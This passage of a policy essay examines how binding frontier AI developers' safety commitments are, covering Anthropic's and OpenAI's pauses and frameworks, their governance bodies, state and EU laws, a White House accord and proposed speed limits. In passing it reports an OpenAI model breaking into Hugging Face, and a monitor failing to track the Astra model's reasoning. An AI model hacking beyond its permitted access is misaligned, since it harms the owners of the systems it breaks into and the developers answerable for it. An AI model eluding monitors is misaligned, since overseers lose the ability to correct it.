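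In October, Amodei answered the broader charge that Anthropic puts its commercial interests first. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had criticized the company's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Calvin listed nine actions that seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the removal of the promise to pause. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that had made AI safer at a cost to the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

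Amodei's list includes the hold on Mythos, biological safeguards strict enough that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei also cites a dispute with the US defense department and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Of Calvin's examples, Amodei calls the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defends the change to the pause promise as necessary for flexibility, and accepts that Anthropic could have handled three others better.

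The list is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money and political favor for things they believe in. It is weaker evidence of whether they would stop building a dangerous model, because only the Mythos decision involved holding back a model, and the company released models of that class four months after it first had them. Amodei also chose the examples.

Amodei argues more broadly that holding back in some ways while staying at the frontier changes what rivals do. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks this "race to the top" works best when the company is at the front, and considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei also writes that if the company ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely,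 "we would stop". This commits the leaders to using their discretion well, but whether the company stops depends entirely on what they come to believe.

In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant its calls for restraint, saying that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Scientific American). The November delay is some evidence against this, since a company going at full speed would not have moved more than 100 people off the teams that build its models.

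Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list involved substantial sacrifices and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme, but he thinks legitimate outside considerations compelled several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. After the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) added in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He also considers the standard among the leaders of the AI race "woefully inadequate". On that view, a company could use its discretion well by today's standard and still leave the main danger in place.

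### Decisions that nobody announced

The public record is incomplete. Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses only after they had happened, on September 1, and companies may have made other pauses that they never disclosed. Leaders may also have refused to train or release a model without announcing it, and nobody can count those refusals. Counting only the public cases could therefore make leaders look less cautious than they are.

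It could also make them look more cautious, because a company has little reason to announce that its leaders refused a delay its safety staff had asked for. Suppose leaders held a model back four times in a year. That would be a strong record if staff had asked for five delays, but if staff had asked for 40, it would suggest that leaders usually went ahead. An outsider reading the companies' announcements could not tell which had happened.

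## What could make a developer's commitment binding

The pauses of 2026 do not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to pause again. A commitment binds a developer if the developer needs someone else's consent to change it, if changing it takes longer than the temptation to abandon it lasts, or if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. Most existing arrangements meet no more than one of these conditions.

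### Who can rewrite a safety framework

Developers can change their own frameworks easily, and no outsider has a vote on those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but it doesn't need the trust's agreement. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Internal councils review how Google DeepMind applies its Frontier Safety Framework, which the company first published in May 2024 and had rewritten twice by September 2025.

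Anthropic has also been changing its RSP more often. It lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. The second came 13 months after the first, while the three that followed the February 2026 rewrite came within 13 weeks. In the last of these, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. That may well be an improvement, but the company would have needed no more permission to make the threshold worse. In either case, it only has to log the change publicly and face any criticism that follows.

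Employees can make it harder for a developer to hide a broken commitment by reporting it, but reports help only if someone acts on them. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that protects staff who report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy and lets them ask informally whether something would count as a violation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times found OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its model broke into Hugging Face.

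### The trust and the safety committee

The LTBT's strongest power is electing a majority of Anthropic's board, which can replace the chief executive. Trustees would struggle to judge when to use this power if they knew only what executives told them, and the April 2026 changes on briefings and outside reviews addressed that weakness. But if the trustees objected to a particular training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the run might finish before they could do either.

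Anthropic's leaders cannot abolish the trust by themselves. But when the company introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic considered the trust an experiment and wanted a way to change it if it went wrong. Stockholders could also use this power if they disliked a decision that was right.

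OpenAI's equivalent has a firmer legal basis. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
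- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can demand safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules permit.
- The committee's chair attends the corporation's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

OpenAI cannot rewrite these terms the way it can rewrite its framework, because the attorneys general could take it to court. But the committee can use its discretion in deciding whether to halt a release, and no threshold obliges it to stop a dangerous model. The committee's independence was also limited at first, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two who did not.

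### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had already found that a legal power can have little practical effect. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. Investors in OpenAI's business had no votes, and the company had warned them to think of their money as something like a donation.

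Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back, but it appointed a new interim chief executive, its second in three days. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, said it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees had also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that deal now looked doubtful.

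By late Tuesday the board had agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The directors lost because the people and computing power that made OpenAI valuable could move to another company within days, which would have left the board in charge of very little. Nobody overruled the directors or showed that they had exceeded their authority. The board has the same weakness under the conditions of 2025, since employees are still free to leave.

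The episode is limited evidence about safety decisions, however. A law firm that reviewed it concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the dispute had not arisen from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Halting one release would be much easier for staff to accept than losing their chief executive. The directors also never explained the removal in a way that convinced employees. A board that stopped a model under a published rule could cite the rule as its explanation, whether or not a court would enforce it.

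### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most heavily to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators, but the company decides what the thresholds and safeguards are.

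New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories still write their own frameworks, but the code allows them to go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable by criteria set in advance. The European Commission can dispute their judgment, and the act lets it order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market.

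| Law | What the developer must meet | If it changes its framework | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its own framework, on subjects the law lists | It publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Its own framework, plus a duty to keep risks acceptable | It sends the update to the EU's AI Office within days | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

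The two state laws do very little to stop developers from amending their rules. A developer in California could loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and publish its reasons the following month. The fines are also small relative to the revenue of a developer like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The European fine is much larger. At that quarter's rate of sales, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. In the earlier example of a model that brings in $4 billion a quarter, a three-month delay cost the company between $2 billion and $4 billion. Even if the fine were certain, it might only just deter the company, and a one-in-ten chance of it would not. The act also bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, which favors fast-growing companies.

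SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and it protects whistleblowers. A court finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than a $1 million fine.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles California's law but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require such audits. An auditor can find that a company broke its framework, but not that the framework's requirements were too weak.

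### Why enforceable promises may be weaker ones

Laws of this kind give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a strict promise would earn a developer goodwill worth $10 million, and there is a 20% chance that it will later break the promise and lose goodwill worth $15 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the promise is worth making. If the law adds a fine of $50 million, the expected loss rises to $13 million and the developer does better not to make the promise, even though there was an 80% chance it would have kept it.

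OpenAI's documents fit this account fairly well. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California, the EU and others, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of cyber capability, and its definition of the highest matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. But it leaves out the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at that level. It has only a general rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable.

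The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework, but it commits OpenAI to less when they appear. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the scale of harm that the Preparedness Framework addresses. It also includes manipulation and loss of control as risks in their own right.

The procedure for changing it is slightly more formal. OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions, and the company must present material ones to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but neither body has to approve them.

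Anthropic made the same division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. This weakens the suspicion that SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, which it did eight weeks after the law took effect. If the compliance framework was the document California would enforce, the company had little legal reason to weaken the RSP. It may still have worried about the ban on misleading statements, which is not confined to the framework.

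The law also cannot explain the earlier changes. Before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, OpenAI had added its clause on rivals, and Anthropic had narrowed its security standard. Competition and the difficulty of meeting the standards explain these changes better. The clearest effect of enforcement so far is that companies now keep two sets of promises, with the stricter instructions in the set that is harder to enforce.

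Lawmakers could write minimum safeguards into the law, as New York nearly did with its ban. They could also let a company strengthen its framework at once but require it to wait, or get consent, before weakening it.

### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for developers to have internal controls that track what models can do and stop them from hacking, and a dedicated team to run those controls. It also calls for an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and follow up on the auditor's findings.

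The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls had not stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

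The accord could gain some force indirectly, because California might treat a signatory's false claim to have followed it as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Companies can avoid this by saying little about whether they follow the accord.

Federal rules have not lasted either. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order that placed safety requirements on AI developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that 17 months later he created a voluntary review of new models. A president can make or cancel an executive order in a day, so a developer's competitors would be unwise to rely on one.

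### Investors and victims in court

Statements in a prospectus are harder to take back than those in a safety framework. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Amending the text afterward does not remove the company's liability. No safety framework contains as strong a penalty for inaccuracy.

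But it penalizes false statements, not dangerous conduct. A company that tells investors it may abandon its safety policy at any time can then do so without having made a false statement. Damages also depend on the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a price of $98.85 on November 30. A buyer in the offering who still held shares at that price would have had no loss to recover under the act's main provision, even if the prospectus had been wrong. Investors may therefore never have a claim if recklessness raises profits.

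People harmed by a model can sue its developer under ordinary law. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Liability has the advantage that a developer cannot reduce it by promising less. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that complying with an AI law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough.

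### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress, and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic were part of that plan. He later wrote that the White House accord had advocated similar steps. The steps are only loosely similar, since an auditor who checks whether controls work may see far less than someone who works alongside the researchers.

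Embedded evaluators could find problems sooner. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration of the company's research, but only 12 weeks after the report came out. An embedded evaluator could have raised the point before publication. They would also learn about delays that safety staff requested and leaders refused.

Access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything, and a company can end that access if the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei wants to write that access into law, on the model of the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors have a mixed record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly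 enough.

### Proposals for a speed limit

The law that Amodei proposed on November 30 would go further. Parekh summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
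- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go into training or use.

Under the second and fifth parts, a developer would for the first time need an outsider's permission to continue. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws.

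The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14. Amodei, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately. Reece thinks this would work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

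One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as research speeds up. If a new generation takes four months to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by half at most. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to three. However fast research becomes, a 60-day wait limits a developer to about six generations a year in which each model helps build the next, while a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule doesn't require anyone to measure how much AI is accelerating research, which METR and Anthropic found difficult, but someone does have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

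In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree among themselves on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, after showing at each threshold that their safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any consequence for a breach. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law, a problem that legislation could avoid.

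OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it mostly reflects pretraining. Later training can make a model much better at hacking while leaving its perplexity unchanged or even raising it. A company could exploit this to stay within a limit, so a checker would need access to the model as it was before the later training.

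OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold might already be close, given how poorly OpenAI's monitor did when it could read only Astra's reasoning.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Rules that preserve the companies' current ranking benefit the leader, but a waiting period and a power to block training would constrain the leader first, since it would reach each threshold before the others.

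### An outside authority has discretion too

A government tester who decides whether safety has kept pace with capability is applying a standard, just as OpenAI's leaders did when they judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Handing the decision to a regulator only moves the problem, as McCallum said of central bank contracts, and the regulator has its own biases. Officials may block too much if they would be blamed for an accident but not for a delayed cure, or too little if they answer to a president opposed to "putting on brakes". An agency's power to halt training would need limits like those on emergency powers, such as expiry dates and review.

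Government is often slower as well. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described an earlier congressional AI task force's proposals as "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, before Congress had acted on them. OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning, so an agency that needed six months to write new requirements would have been regulating a model OpenAI had already replaced.

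A slow regulator does less harm when a company wants to relax a safeguard than when it needs to add one. If developers could tighten their rules immediately and needed the regulator's consent only to loosen them, slow decisions would delay product releases without holding up new safeguards. There would be exceptions, such as a model that defenders urgently needed to repair their software, where delaying the release would also delay protection.

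A developer knows far more than any official about how fast its research is going, but the government may know more about weapons. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defense that no private company can replicate. But the government can have this knowledge without having a working regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for listing obligations, including severe-risk tests and third-party audits, without stating what has to be in place before anyone can carry them out.

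Any such law would also have to settle what happens if the authority doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as approval, an overworked agency leaves the decision with the company, whereas counting it as refusal makes the company pause until the agency gets through its backlog. American drug regulation uses both defaults. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.
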